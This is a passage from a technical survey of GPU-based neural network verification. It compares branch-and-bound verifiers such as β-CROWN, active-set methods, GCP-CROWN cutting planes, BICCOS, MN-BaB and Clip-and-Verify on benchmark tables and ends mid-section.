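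Average times also don't show how early a verifier solves its problems. ERAN, which pushes sets of possible values through the network, solved 95 of the 100 Base properties, more than any GPU verifier in the table. If its timeouts count as an hour each, it averaged about 660 seconds on the properties it solved. β-CROWN solved over 90% of the properties within 10 seconds on all three networks, so with a limit of a few minutes it would solve far more than ERAN.

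### Tighter bounds on a GPU

The active-set row in the table shows that tighter bounds can be worthwhile on a GPU too. In *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Active Sets*, De Palma, Behl and colleagues (2021) argue that the GPU methods of the time were often too loose for harder properties because they all solved the triangle relaxation or a weaker one. The triangle relaxation treats z, the input to a neuron's activation function, as a single number and ignores the individual inputs that produced it. A relaxation that Ross Anderson and others published in 2020 keeps track of them.

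For example, the first neuron in the small network from the earlier sections outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂), where both inputs range from −1 to 1. Since neither input exceeds 1, the output is at most x₂ + 1 and at most x₁ + 1. The triangle's upper side, (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1, is the average of these two limits, so the lower of the two is always at least as tight.

The second neuron, ReLU(x₁ − x₂), is at most 1 − x₂ for the same reason. The two outputs therefore sum to at most (x₂ + 1) + (1 − x₂) = 2, so f = 2.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is at least 0.5. This bound is the exact minimum, and it proves the property at the root. The triangle relaxation gave a lower bound of −0.5 and needed five nodes.

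A neuron with n inputs has one such inequality for every subset of its inputs, or 2ⁿ in total. For 100 inputs this is about 10³⁰, far too many to write down. The active-set method works with only a few of them:

1. Start with the triangle relaxation and give each constraint a price, as PDLP does.
2. Improve the prices with gradient steps.
3. For each neuron, find the inequality that the current solution violates most, and add a price for it.
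4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the time runs out.

In the example, one solution of the triangle relaxation is x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, with both neurons at 1.5. One inequality limits the first neuron to at most x₂ + 1, which is 1 here. The solution violates it by 0.5, so the method adds it. The method also adds the inequality that limits the second neuron to at most 1 − x₂, and these two inequalities are enough to give the exact answer. Like β-CROWN, the method can stop at any point and still return a valid bound.

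Each of these inequalities involves only some of a neuron's weights, and which weights it involves differs between neurons and subdomains, so the GPU can no longer multiply a whole batch by one shared weight matrix. Wang and colleagues point out that the method needs "masked" passes through the network, which require special low-level convolution code. The additional dual variables also take up memory. *Scaling the Convex Barrier with Sparse Dual Algorithms* adds a second solver, Saddle Point, that uses less memory.

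The table compares active sets with Lagrangian decomposition, which solves the triangle relaxation. Both verifiers use BaBSR's splitting rule.

| Network | Method | Solved | Branches | Time per branch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | Lagrangian decomposition | 80 | 195,480 | 4.1 ms | 808 s |
| Base | Active set | 93 | 12,005 | 32 ms | 382 s |
| Wide | Lagrangian decomposition | 90 | 74,203 | 6.8 ms | 506 s |
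| Wide | Active set | 97 | 2,233 | 74 ms | 166 s |
| Deep | Lagrangian decomposition | 96 | 12,723 | 21 ms | 266 s |
| Deep | Active set | 98 | 2,492 | 76 ms | 190 s |

On Base, a branch took 7.7 times as long with active sets as with Lagrangian decomposition, but the tree had 16 times fewer branches, so the average time halved. On Wide, a branch took 11 times as long and the tree had 33 times fewer branches. The real reduction in tree size is probably larger, because Lagrangian decomposition timed out more often and its unfinished trees would have kept growing.

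A verifier can also start with looser bounds and switch to active sets later in the search. On Wide, this verifier needed 4,051 branches at 43 milliseconds each, while one that used active sets throughout needed 2,233 at 74 milliseconds each. Their average times were similar, at 173 and 166 seconds. The two verifiers' times were also within 7% of each other on both Base and Deep.

An LP solver offers no comparable compromise between speed and tightness. De Palma and colleagues tried stopping Gurobi early to get faster, looser bounds. The bounds became much worse, but the running time barely fell because each simplex step takes so long.

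### Active sets against β-CROWN

On Base, β-CROWN bounded 42 times as many subdomains as the active-set verifier and spent about 1/72 as much time on each. It solved only one more property, and its average time was 1.7 times shorter. On Wide, both solved 97 properties. Hardware alone could account for differences this small.

Wang and colleagues also ran several methods themselves on another set of networks, which removes most of the hardware problem. They counted how many of 200 test images per network each method could prove robust. The active-set verifier, in the version that starts with looser bounds, and Fast-and-Complete had a three-minute limit. Wang and colleagues imitated Fast-and-Complete by switching off β in their own code. The table gives the results for an MNIST network and two CIFAR-10 networks.

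| Method | MNIST CNN-A-Adv | CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Adv | CIFAR-10 CNN-A-Mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| CROWN, whole region only | 1.0%, 0.1 s | 35.5%, 0.6 s | 23.5%, 0.4 s |
| LP, whole region only | 14.0%, 40 s | 36.0%, 122 s | 25.0%, 95 s |
| SDP-FO, whole region only | 43.4%, over 20 h | 39.6%, over 25 h | 39.6%, over 25 h |
| Branching with active sets | 63.0%, 117 s | 41.0%, 79 s | 30.0%, 122 s |
| Branching with tuned α | 66.0%, 49 s | 41.5%, 14 s | 33.0%, 79 s |
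| Branching with β-CROWN | 70.5%, 21 s | 44.0%, 5.8 s | 41.5%, 50 s |
| Images without a known counterexample | 76.5% | 50.0% | 53.0% |

β-CROWN proved the most images on all three networks and took the least time of the branching methods. It used a better splitting rule than the active-set verifier, filtered smart branching instead of BaBSR, so the gap isn't due to the bounds alone. Wang and colleagues also plotted both methods with the BaBSR rule on four random MNIST images, and β-CROWN raised the lower bound faster on each of them.

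SDP-FO is the extreme case of a few tight bounds. It uses a semidefinite relaxation, which can capture interactions between neurons that linear constraints miss, and takes two to three hours per property on a GPU, according to its own paper. Wang and colleagues compared its bounds with those of β-CROWN for two networks on 100 random images. After three minutes of branching, β-CROWN's bounds were tighter on every image.

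A single LP on the whole region verified few images that CROWN alone could not, except on the MNIST network, where it took 40 seconds to reach 14%. Most of the gain came from branching.

### Small trees on Deep

Deep has about as many ReLUs as Wide, but β-CROWN solved every property on it with an average of only 205 branches and 6.1 seconds per property. That is 30 milliseconds per branch, about 67 times as long as on Base. Wang and colleagues had set the batch size to 1,024, so searches this small never filled a batch.

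With filtered smart branching, β-CROWN needed 41 branches instead of 205, but the average time fell only to 5.7 seconds. Most of that time must therefore be spent on work that does not depend on the size of the tree, such as tuning the bounds for the whole region.

On Deep, tighter bounds did not reduce the average time either. Joint tuning of the intermediate-layer bounds shrank the tree by 60%, from 100 branches, but raised the average time by 9%, from 5.2 seconds. The GPU could have bounded the untuned tree's 59 extra subdomains in almost no additional time. On Base, where the trees are large enough for their size to matter, joint tuning cut the average time from 140 to 118 seconds.

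The multipliers β, in contrast, tighten the bounds at almost no extra time per branch. Without joint tuning, β-CROWN with only α took 1.00 milliseconds per branch on Base and left six properties unsolved, while adding β raised the time to 1.05 milliseconds and left three unsolved. Wang and colleagues found that tuning β made more difference than tuning α.

### Batching and bound quality separately

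When verifiers moved from LPs to GPUs, both the bounding method and the batching changed. Xu and colleagues measured the two changes separately with Fast-and-Complete. The table lists average times in seconds.

| Verifier | Base easy | Base medium | Base hard | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR, LPs on a CPU | 522 | 1,335 | 2,875 | 3,326 | 2,855 |
| Batches, untuned bounds | 587 | 1,470 | 3,014 | 3,457 | 2,999 |
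| One at a time, tuned bounds | 94 | 362 | 1,384 | 737 | 287 |
| Batches, tuned bounds | 12 | 42 | 634 | 375 | 82 |

With batching alone, the GPU verifier was 4 to 12% slower than BaBSR on every set because its untuned bounds were too loose. The LP fallback may also have contributed, since the verifier runs at about BaBSR's speed once the fallback starts.

Without batching, the verifier with tuned bounds was 2 to 10 times faster than BaBSR. Batching made it a further 2 to 9 times faster, as described in the previous section. Tuning made a larger difference than batching on every set. When the verifier already worked in batches, tuning made it 49 times faster on the easy properties and 37 times faster on Deep.

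The factors for the hard properties and for Wide are less reliable. Runs on Wide with untuned bounds averaged 3,457 seconds, so nearly all of them must have hit the one-hour limit, and the true gain from tuning is larger than the table shows.

The table leaves out untuned bounds computed one subdomain at a time. That combination would presumably have been the slowest, but without it the table doesn't show how much batching helps when the bounds are loose.

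### Running without a GPU

Bound propagation also works on a CPU. Xu and colleagues ran Fast-and-Complete without a GPU on one, two, four and eight CPU cores. It became faster with more cores, though not in proportion, and remained much slower than with a GPU, especially on Wide and Deep. Even on one core, it was much faster than BaBSR and about as fast as the LP verifier that chooses its splits with a graph neural network and needs a GPU to run that network.

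Wang and colleagues repeated this test with β-CROWN and filtered smart branching. These are their results on Base:

| Hardware | Solved | Branches | Time per branch | Average time | Average time if solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 CPU core | 96 | 7,886 | 32 ms | 249 s | 110 s |
| 16 CPU cores | 96 | 10,271 | 22 ms | 223 s | 82 s |
| 1 GPU | 97 | 208,018 | 0.57 ms | 118 s | 11 s |

On a single CPU core, β-CROWN solved 96 properties and took less time on average than any of the GPU verifiers that Wang and colleagues compared it with on this network. The best of those, BaDNB, took 309 seconds. The CPU, a Ryzen 9 5950X, was fast, but β-CROWN's better bounds and splits clearly account for much of its lead.

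The GPU bounded 56 times as many subdomains per second as one core, and solved one of the four properties that the core left unsolved. In an hour, one core gets through about 114,000 branches and the GPU about 6.3 million. In a tree that doubles at every level, this lets the GPU search 5.8 levels deeper. The other three properties needed more than 5.8 extra levels.

On problems that both the CPU and the GPU could solve, the GPU was about ten times faster, which matters when the time limit is a few minutes. The times on Deep are directly comparable because the search builds the same tree of 41 branches on any hardware. One core took 47.5 seconds, 16 cores took 44.0, and the GPU took 5.7.

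Sixteen cores were only about 10% faster than one in both cases. Wang and colleagues suspect that PyTorch, the software library they used, does not spread this kind of work well across many cores. They also expect the GPU's advantage to grow on larger networks, because these three are very small.

### Where exact solvers win

On small enough networks, a general solver such as Gurobi can beat batched bound propagation by solving the problem exactly. The verifier passes it a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), which is an LP in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each unstable neuron gets a variable δ that must be 0 or 1, with the constraints

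- h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z
- h ≤ uδ
- h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

The constraints force h = z if δ = 1 and h = 0 if δ = 0. The MILP therefore represents the ReLU exactly, and the solver branches on δ much as a verifier splits neurons. If δ can take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. MILP solvers also automatically add cutting planes, which tighten the relaxation at each node.

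Solving MILPs quickly becomes too slow as networks grow. On Base, the MILP-based MIPplanet timed out on 68 of the 100 properties. It did relatively better on the other two networks, with 46 timeouts on Wide and 40 on Deep, about as many as BaBSR's 49 and 39. β-CROWN timed out on at most three properties on each of these two networks.

On smaller networks, a few tight bounds can beat many loose ones, as the CPU section described for Bunel and colleagues' synthetic networks and for *FocusBranch*. Their search trees are often too small to fill a batch, so α,β-CROWN itself has a mode that uses MILPs for small networks.

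A verifier can also use MILPs only for the intermediate-layer bounds and run the search on the GPU. Wang and colleagues did this for four fully connected MNIST networks with 5 or 8 layers of 100 or 200 neurons. Gurobi used 80% of the time budget to compute the bounds on 16 CPU threads, and β-CROWN used the remaining 20% for branch and bound.

Giving up 80% of the search time to compute MILP bounds can be worthwhile even when a GPU can bound thousands of subdomains per second, because the verifier computes these bounds only once and every subdomain inherits them. To break even, the tree has to be five times smaller, or about 2.3 levels shallower. If the MILPs prove that three neurons are stable which every branch would otherwise have split, the tree becomes eight times smaller. A MILP solver can also stop early, because it always has a valid bound to return.

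The table shows the share of 1,000 images that each method proved robust on these networks. PRIMA, the strongest of the other methods, relaxes several neurons together but does not branch.

| Network | CROWN | PRIMA | MILP bounds, then β-CROWN | Images without a known counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 16.0% | 51.0% | 69.9% | 84.2% |
| 8 × 100 | 18.2% | 42.8% | 62.0% | 82.0% |
| 5 × 200 | 29.2% | 69.0% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
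| 8 × 200 | 25.9% | 62.4% | 73.5% | 91.1% |

The combination took 86 to 103 seconds per image on average, compared with 159 to 395 seconds for PRIMA. Wang and colleagues say that the MILP bounds helped on these networks, but the comparison does not include β-CROWN without them, so the size of the gain is unclear. The share of images left undecided reached 20% on the network with 8 layers of 100 neurons. They found that MILPs do not scale beyond networks of about this size, and tuned the intermediate-layer bounds on the GPU for all the others.

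### Later results

These measurements date from 2021, and the benchmark has since become too easy for the leading verifiers. In 2022, Huan Zhang and colleagues added cutting planes to β-CROWN and reported solving every property for Base, Wide and Deep, including those on which β-CROWN had timed out after millions of branches.

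## Tighter bounds that still run in batches

*General Cutting Planes for Bound-Propagation-Based Neural Network Verification* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) adds cutting planes to the backward pass of β-CROWN, so a GPU can enforce the same cuts on a whole batch of subdomains without an LP solver. These cuts solved the last properties of Base, Wide and Deep. Later methods tighten the bounds in similar ways. All of these methods add arithmetic to every subdomain, so by the rule from the CPU section, they save time only if they shrink the tree by a larger factor than they slow down each node.

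### A cut as one more multiplier

A cutting plane, or cut, is an extra linear constraint that tightens the relaxation without excluding any values the real network can produce. The triangle relaxation of the small network from the earlier sections, f(x) = 2.5 − ReLU(p) − ReLU(q), allows the two ReLU outputs h₁ and h₂ to add up to 3, but in the real network they never add up to more than 2. The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 is therefore a valid cut.

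The verifier enforces the cut the way β-CROWN enforces a split constraint. It picks a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds β(h₁ + h₂ − 2) to f, which is never positive where the cut holds. In the backward pass, the row on the two outputs changes from [−1, −1] to [β − 1, β − 1], and the constant from 2.5 to 2.5 − 2β. The rest of the pass runs as before.

| β | Row on (h₁, h₂) | Constant | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
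| 0 | [−1, −1] | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.5 | [−0.5, −0.5] | 1.5 | 0 |
| 1 | [0, 0] | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With β = 1 the bound equals the true minimum, and the verifier proves the property at the root instead of after five nodes.

Zhang and colleagues' general version, GCP-CROWN, accepts as a cut any linear inequality over the inputs and outputs of neurons in any combination of layers. When the backward pass reaches a layer, the verifier adds β times the cut's coefficients to the row, once for the ReLU outputs and once for the inputs. It tunes β by gradient ascent together with the slopes α.

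A cut can also involve the indicators δ from the MILP encoding, which are 1 for an active neuron and 0 for an inactive one. Many of the classical cuts in MILP solvers use them. The triangle relaxation has no δ, so GCP-CROWN needs a formula that converts a coefficient on δ into a different upper line for the neuron. For example, the cut δ ≥ 1 requires a neuron to be active. If the verifier applies it to the neuron with input q, whose limits are −2 and 2, it adds β(1 − δ) to f. For β between 0 and 2, the neuron's contribution to f then becomes

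−((2 + β)/4)·q − 1 + β/2.

At β = 0 this is −q/2 − 1, the usual upper side of the triangle. At β = 2 it is −q, so the bound is exact for this neuron, as if the verifier had split it.

### One set of cuts for the whole batch

GCP-CROWN generates its cuts for the whole region. They hold in every subdomain because a subdomain only adds split constraints to the original problem. The GPU can therefore store one copy of the cut coefficients, and each subdomain needs only its own multipliers, one per cut.

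In the memory section's example of a network with 3,000 ReLUs and a 24 GB GPU, each subdomain took 132 kB. A cut with coefficients for the input, output and indicator of every ReLU has 9,000 entries, or 36 kB, so 1,000 such cuts take 36 MB. Each subdomain's 1,000 multipliers, with their gradients and running averages, take 16 kB.

| | Shared cuts | Separate cuts for each subdomain |
|---|---|---|
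| Cut coefficients | 36 MB in total | 36 MB per subdomain |
| Multipliers | 16 kB per subdomain | 16 kB per subdomain |
| Subdomains that fit in 24 GB | about 160,000 | about 660 |

Separate cuts for each subdomain could be tighter, because they can take that subdomain's splits into account. But they would use up the memory needed for batching, as separate intermediate-layer bounds do.

Sharing the cut coefficients saves memory but does not reduce the arithmetic. The GPU still multiplies the matrix of multipliers by the matrix of cut coefficients. For 1,000 dense cuts, this takes up to nine million multiplications per subdomain, compared with one million for the weights between two fully connected layers of 1,000 neurons. A verifier therefore cannot add cuts without limit, although a cut that involves only a few neurons adds very little work.

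### Cuts from a MILP solver

A verifier also has to find good cuts. Zhang and colleagues noticed that a MILP solver could sometimes quickly solve properties on which GPU verifiers timed out, while exploring far fewer branches. Before branching, a MILP solver looks for cuts that connect neurons across several layers.

They therefore run CPLEX, a commercial MILP solver, on the CPU with branching switched off, so that it only looks for cuts. They chose it over Gurobi because Gurobi cannot export its cuts. Meanwhile, the GPU runs branch and bound without waiting for CPLEX. In each round, the verifier collects any new cuts and applies them to the subdomains it bounds afterward. If CPLEX finds none, the search continues as ordinary β-CROWN.

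Without cuts, the search order barely matters for a true property. GCP-CROWN adds cuts during the search, so subdomains bounded later benefit from more of them. When the pool holds more subdomains than fit in a batch, the verifier therefore takes those with the highest bounds first, the reverse of the usual order. These are the easiest to prove and often don't need the later cuts. Starting with the hardest ones would create many more subdomains while the cuts are still weak.

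The table compares three verifiers on the 100 properties of each CIFAR-10 network. The third passes the problem to Gurobi as a MILP that uses intermediate-layer bounds tuned on the GPU.

| Network | Verifier | Unsolved | Branches | Time per branch | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | β-CROWN | 3 | 208,018 | 0.57 ms | 118 s |
| Base | GCP-CROWN | 0 | 2,581 | 1.6 ms | 4.1 s |
| Base | Gurobi | 3 | 8,523 | 39 ms | 336 s |
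| Wide | β-CROWN | 2 | 116,913 | 0.67 ms | 78 s |
| Wide | GCP-CROWN | 0 | 2,095 | 1.4 ms | 3.0 s |
| Wide | Gurobi | 0 | 2,030 | 100 ms | 204 s |
| Deep | β-CROWN | 0 | 41 | 138 ms | 5.7 s |
| Deep | GCP-CROWN | 0 | 111 | 35 ms | 3.9 s |
| Deep | Gurobi | 0 | 1,364 | 56 ms | 77 s |

On Base, a branch took 2.8 times as long with cuts, and the average tree was 81 times smaller. Timeouts exaggerate the reduction in tree size. The three properties that β-CROWN failed to solve account for 108 of the 118 seconds it averaged per property and, at its average speed, for about nine tenths of its branches. On the other 97, it averaged roughly 19,000 branches and 10.5 seconds. GCP-CROWN averaged 2,581 branches and 4.1 seconds with the three hard properties included. Cuts therefore made the ordinary trees at least seven times smaller and the search about 2.6 times faster. They helped most on the hard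 properties, which β-CROWN left unsolved after millions of branches and GCP-CROWN proved within a few minutes.

On Deep, GCP-CROWN needed more branches than β-CROWN but less time. However, the β-CROWN figures come from Wang and colleagues' earlier paper and may have been measured on different hardware, so this comparison may be unreliable.

On Wide, GCP-CROWN and Gurobi both had strong cuts and explored about the same number of branches, but Gurobi took almost 70 times as long. This is mainly because Gurobi solves an LP at each node, while GCP-CROWN runs a few backward passes, though Gurobi's time also includes finding the cuts.

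On oval21, a harder set of 30 properties, GCP-CROWN proved 23, while α,β-CROWN without these cuts proved 11 in the 2021 competition. An attack had found counterexamples to three of the 30, so at most 27 could be proved. The gain was smaller on CNN-B-Adv, a larger CIFAR-10 network, where cuts raised the share of images proved from 46.5% to 48.5% but also increased the average time from 32 to 58 seconds.

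### Cuts from subdomains already proved

MILP solvers struggle with large networks and may not return a single cut before time runs out. *Scalable Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-bound Inferred Cutting Planes* (Zhou, Brix and colleagues, 2024) introduces BICCOS, which instead derives cuts from the branch-and-bound search.

Suppose the verifier has proved the subdomain with p ≥ 0 and q < 0. Any counterexample must then lie elsewhere, so the verifier may assume that p is not active while q is inactive. In terms of the indicators, this is

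δₚ − δ_q ≤ 0.

In general, the sum of the indicators of the neurons split as active, minus the sum of the indicators of those split as inactive, is at most one less than the number of neurons split as active. Unlike the cuts above, this one excludes valid inputs to the real network, but only those for which the verifier has already proved the property.

The cut is useless in the tree it came from, because every other branch of that tree differs from the proved one in the state of at least one split neuron and so already satisfies the cut. In the example, the other two leaves have p < 0, or p ≥ 0 and q ≥ 0, and δₚ − δ_q ≤ 0 holds in both.

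BICCOS therefore tries to shorten each cut. For every proved subdomain, it scores the splits by how much each one raised the bound, drops some of those that raised it least, and bounds the subdomain again without them. It always keeps a split whose multiplier is positive, since that split is helping the current bound. If the bound is still positive, the shorter list of splits gives a stronger cut, and the verifier tries to drop more. In the example, the constraint q < 0 is enough on its own, because the bound is 0.5 without any restriction on p. The cut becomes δ_q ≥ 1, the indicator cut worked out above. With β = 2, this cut raises the bound on the subdomain p ≥ 0 from −0.5 to 0.5, which proves that subdomain without splitting q.

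Each attempt to shorten a cut requires computing at least one extra bound, so BICCOS adds work outside the branch-and-bound tree as well as inside it. It searches breadth-first because subdomains near the root have few splits and therefore produce shorter cuts.

**Multi-tree search** produces cuts before the main search begins. The verifier grows several shallow trees, each starting with a different split, and shares every cut among them. In the small network, one tree could split on p first and another on q. The second tree immediately proves q < 0, and its cut closes the open half of the first tree. After a short time limit, the verifier continues with only the tree it has expanded most often.

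Splitting a neuron in one subdomain makes these cuts harder to share across a batch, because the neuron's indicator becomes a constant there but is still a variable in others. Zhou and colleagues extended the backward pass to handle split neurons correctly with the original coefficients, so all subdomains can use one matrix. Rewriting the cuts to match each subdomain would have required separate copies.

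They compared BICCOS with β-CROWN and with GCP-CROWN's MILP cuts, running all three themselves. The table gives the number of properties proved, the average time and, in the last column, the number of properties with no known counterexample.

| Benchmark | β-CROWN | MILP cuts | BICCOS | Possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| oval22 | 20, 23 s | 25, 32 s | 26, 60 s | 29 |
| CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet, 2022 | 70, 18 s | 69, 19 s | 72, 13 s | 95 |
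| CIFAR-100, 2024 | 119, 15 s | 119, 19 s | 125, 13 s | 168 |
| TinyImageNet, 2024 | 135, 29 s | 134, 32 s | 140, 14 s | 157 |

The networks for the image datasets CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet have 14 to 32 million parameters. MILP cuts did not help on them and made the verifier slightly slower, while BICCOS proved a few more properties in less time. On the much smaller oval22 networks, MILP cuts gave most of the gain. BICCOS proved one more property there but took almost twice as long on average, partly because it solved harder properties.

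In the paper's ablation on ten benchmarks, adding multi-tree search to BICCOS raised the share of properties proved on two, left it unchanged on four and lowered it on four. These results do not support the paper's claim that multi-tree search brings a significant improvement. The highest scores mostly come from an automatic setting that can also turn on MILP cuts for networks small enough to benefit.

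### Constraints on several neurons at once

The inequality h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2 links two neurons of the same layer. PRIMA, the method from the previous section that relaxes groups of neurons but does not branch, generates such constraints systematically. *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022) presents MN-BaB, a GPU branch-and-bound verifier that uses them.

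MN-BaB gives each multi-neuron constraint its own multiplier γ. At every ReLU layer, the backward pass runs in three steps:

1. Add γ times the constraint's output coefficients to the row on the ReLU outputs.
2. Replace each ReLU by its upper or lower line, as in CROWN.
3. Add γ times the constraint's input coefficients, and the β terms for split neurons, to the row on the ReLU inputs.

MN-BaB also uses the multipliers to choose splits. A large γ means that the constraint strongly affects the bound, so MN-BaB prefers to split the neurons in such constraints. It can also adjust a split's expected improvement for the computing time the split is likely to need.

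Unlike β-CROWN in its usual setting, MN-BaB computes intermediate-layer bounds with the same tightened procedure. To save memory, the neurons in a layer share one set of parameters for their lower bounds and another for their upper bounds.

Ferrari and colleagues report gains of up to 28% in the share of images certified. The gains were largest on networks not trained to be easy to verify. Such networks have many unstable neurons, so a single split changes little and a tighter bound helps more.

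The results were much weaker on the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks on which Zhang and colleagues compared it with β-CROWN:

| Network | MN-BaB | β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 42.5%, 68 s | 44.0%, 5.8 s |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.0%, 38 s | 46.0%, 5.6 s |
| CNN-A-Mix | 35.0%, 140 s | 41.5%, 50 s |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 49.0%, 71 s | 50.5%, 5.9 s |

Even with a limit of 600 seconds per image, MN-BaB never verified more images than β-CROWN. On these networks, the tighter bounds evidently did not remove enough subdomains to make up for the extra time spent bounding each one.

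Generating multi-neuron constraints for only a few neurons would take less time. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (Shmuel and Katz, May 2026) proposes this for Marabou, a verifier that has long competed with α,β-CROWN. The method first bounds every neuron with a single-neuron relaxation. It then selects a small set of neurons, generates multi-neuron constraints for that set only, tightens the bounds with them, and repeats until it reaches a stopping condition.

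The method selects neurons with the scoring rules that other verifiers use to choose splits. A high score marks a neuron whose triangle relaxation loosens the bound, and a joint constraint can remove some of that looseness without splitting the problem into two subdomains. Its bounds are never looser than those of the single-neuron method it starts from.

On fully connected MNIST networks, Marabou solved 49% more queries with this method than without it, and its running time fell by 17%. The comparison was with other tightening methods inside Marabou, not with a GPU verifier. It shows that a few well-chosen neurons can be enough, but it does not show how well the method would work in batches.

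### Clipping the input region

Cuts and multi-neuron constraints mostly tighten the final bound on f. The intermediate-layer bounds usually keep their root values because recomputing them for every subdomain takes too long. *Clip-and-Verify*, by Zhou and colleagues, tightens them without a new backward pass.

At the root, the verifier stores the linear function of the network's inputs that the backward pass produces for each hidden neuron. If only part of the input region is relevant to a subdomain, the verifier can minimise the same function over that part and get a tighter intermediate-layer bound.

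Zhou and colleagues report that, for a network with hidden layers of 4,096, 2,048 and 100 neurons, a full new pass can take 10 seconds per subdomain, while minimising the stored functions again takes 0.3 seconds. The whole batch can also share the stored functions, as it can share a set of cuts.

**Relaxed clipping** shrinks the box of inputs. For the small network, CROWN's linear lower bound on f at the root is 0.5 − x₁. The property therefore already holds wherever x₁ ≤ 0.5, and the verifier only has to examine inputs with x₁ between 0.5 and 1. CROWN's bound on that box is 0.1 (see the input-splitting table in the batch-size section), so the search ends after two nodes instead of five.

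In general, the verifier has a linear constraint a·x + c ≤ 0 that describes the part still to be proved. For an input xᵢ with a positive coefficient, the constraint gives a new upper limit:

xᵢ ≤ (−c − the smallest possible sum of the other terms)/aᵢ.

A negative coefficient gives a lower limit in the same way. The GPU can evaluate this formula for every input, constraint and subdomain in parallel. If an input's lower limit exceeds its upper limit, the subdomain is empty and the verifier discards it.

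When the verifier splits the input region, the constraint comes from the parent's bound on f. Zhou and colleagues found it better to split a box first and then clip each half with the parent's constraint, which they call reordering. When the verifier splits neurons, the splits provide the constraints. A split z ≥ 0 implies that the neuron's linear upper bound is at least zero, which constrains the inputs.

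**Complete clipping** uses a constraint without first turning it into a box. Suppose a hidden neuron receives 2x₁ + x₂, both inputs range from −1 to 1, and a split requires x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. Relaxed clipping cannot shrink the box, because every value of x₁ and x₂ still occurs somewhere in the remaining region, so the neuron's lower bound stays at −3. But that bound requires both inputs to be −1, which the split rules out. The true minimum is −1, at (−1, 1).

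To find it, the verifier adds a multiplier for the constraint, as in β-CROWN, and minimises (2 − β)x₁ + (1 − β)x₂ over the box. The result is −|2 − β| − |1 − β|:

| β | Lower bound on the neuron |
|---|---|
| 0 | −3 |
| 1 | −1 |
| 2 | −1 |
| 3 | −3 |

The bound is piecewise linear in β, and its slope changes only where a coefficient becomes zero, here at β = 1 and β = 2. The verifier can sort these points and pick the best one without gradient steps. With several constraints, it optimises one multiplier at a time and keeps the others fixed. The resulting bound is always valid, though one pass may not find the best combination of multipliers.

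Complete clipping takes more work than relaxed clipping because the verifier repeats it for every neuron it tightens, in every subdomain. If there are too many unstable neurons, the verifier applies it only to those with the highest BaBSR scores, though the others still benefit from the smaller box. Complete clipping is still far faster than solving LPs. Zhou and colleagues put Gurobi into the same search and stopped each LP after ten simplex steps. A round took 2.47 seconds with Gurobi and 0.0028 seconds with complete clipping, with similar accuracy.

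### When clipping pays

Zhou and colleagues measured both versions on three benchmarks that verifiers solve by input splitting. The lsnc benchmark contains neural controllers, acasxu contains the aircraft collision-avoidance networks from the CPU section, and nn4sys contains networks meant for use inside computer systems. The relaxed rows below include reordering, and the complete rows add complete clipping to relaxed clipping.

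| Benchmark | Clipping | Subdomains | Time per subdomain | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | none | 142.3 million | 0.8 µs | 115 s |
| lsnc | relaxed | 66.4 million | 1.5 µs | 98 s |
| lsnc | complete | 5.3 million | 15.8 µs | 84 s |
| acasxu | none | 7.2 million | 39 µs | 281 s |
| acasxu | relaxed | 2.6 million | 59 µs | 150 s |
| acasxu | complete | 1.5 million | 110 µs | 169 s |
| nn4sys | none | 4.4 million | 356 µs | 1,581 s |
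| nn4sys | relaxed | 2.3 million | 507 µs | 1,166 s |
| nn4sys | complete | 2.1 million | 1,329 µs | 2,846 s |

The times are totals over all the properties the verifier proved, which were 40 for lsnc, 194 for nn4sys and 138 or 139 for acasxu. The paper's table does not label the subdomain counts, but they must be totals too, because an average of 142 million per lsnc property would mean that the GPU bounded about 49 million subdomains per second.

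On lsnc, complete clipping reduced the number of subdomains by a factor of 26.7, or 96%, but made each one take 19.5 times as long. The total time fell by 27%, which saved only 31 seconds over 40 properties, less than a second each. On nn4sys, the number of subdomains fell by a factor of 2.1, but each took 3.7 times as long, so the total time rose by 80%. These figures show how far apart the two factors were. They don't test the rule that clipping saves time only when the number of subdomains falls by a larger factor than the time per subdomain rises, because the time per subdomain is calculated from the total.

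Relaxed clipping is the fairer baseline for complete clipping, since a verifier would otherwise use the faster version. Measured this way, the case for complete clipping is weaker:

| Benchmark | Fewer subdomains | Longer per subdomain | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | 12.4 times | 10.7 times | 14% less |
| acasxu | 1.7 times | 1.9 times | 12% more |
| nn4sys | 1.07 times | 2.6 times | 144% more |

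On acasxu, complete clipping takes 40% less time than no clipping but more time than relaxed clipping. On nn4sys, relaxed clipping already removes almost every subdomain that complete clipping can remove, so the extra work of complete clipping has almost no benefit.

The time complete clipping adds per subdomain also differs widely, from about 15 microseconds on lsnc to almost 1,000 on nn4sys. This is probably because it solves a separate small problem for each neuron it tightens, and the number of neurons varies. Relaxed clipping adds 0.7 to 150 microseconds and reduced the total time on all three benchmarks. Zhou and colleagues recommend always using it.

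Complete clipping is most useful when the tree is very large. Three control problems from recent research require a proof over a large region of a system's states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN could not finish the two quadrotor problems within three days. On the smaller one, relaxed clipping finished in 58 hours with 2.6 billion subdomains, and complete clipping finished in 22 hours with 1.1 billion. On the larger one, only complete clipping finished, after 29 hours.

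On the smaller quadrotor problem, each subdomain took 80 microseconds with relaxed clipping and 71 with complete clipping. The tighter bounds added no time per subdomain, so total time fell at least in proportion to the number of subdomains. This may be because complete clipping finds some subdomains to be empty before the verifier has to bound them.

The gains are smaller when the verifier splits neurons, as it does for image classifiers. These are the numbers of properties proved, all on the same hardware:

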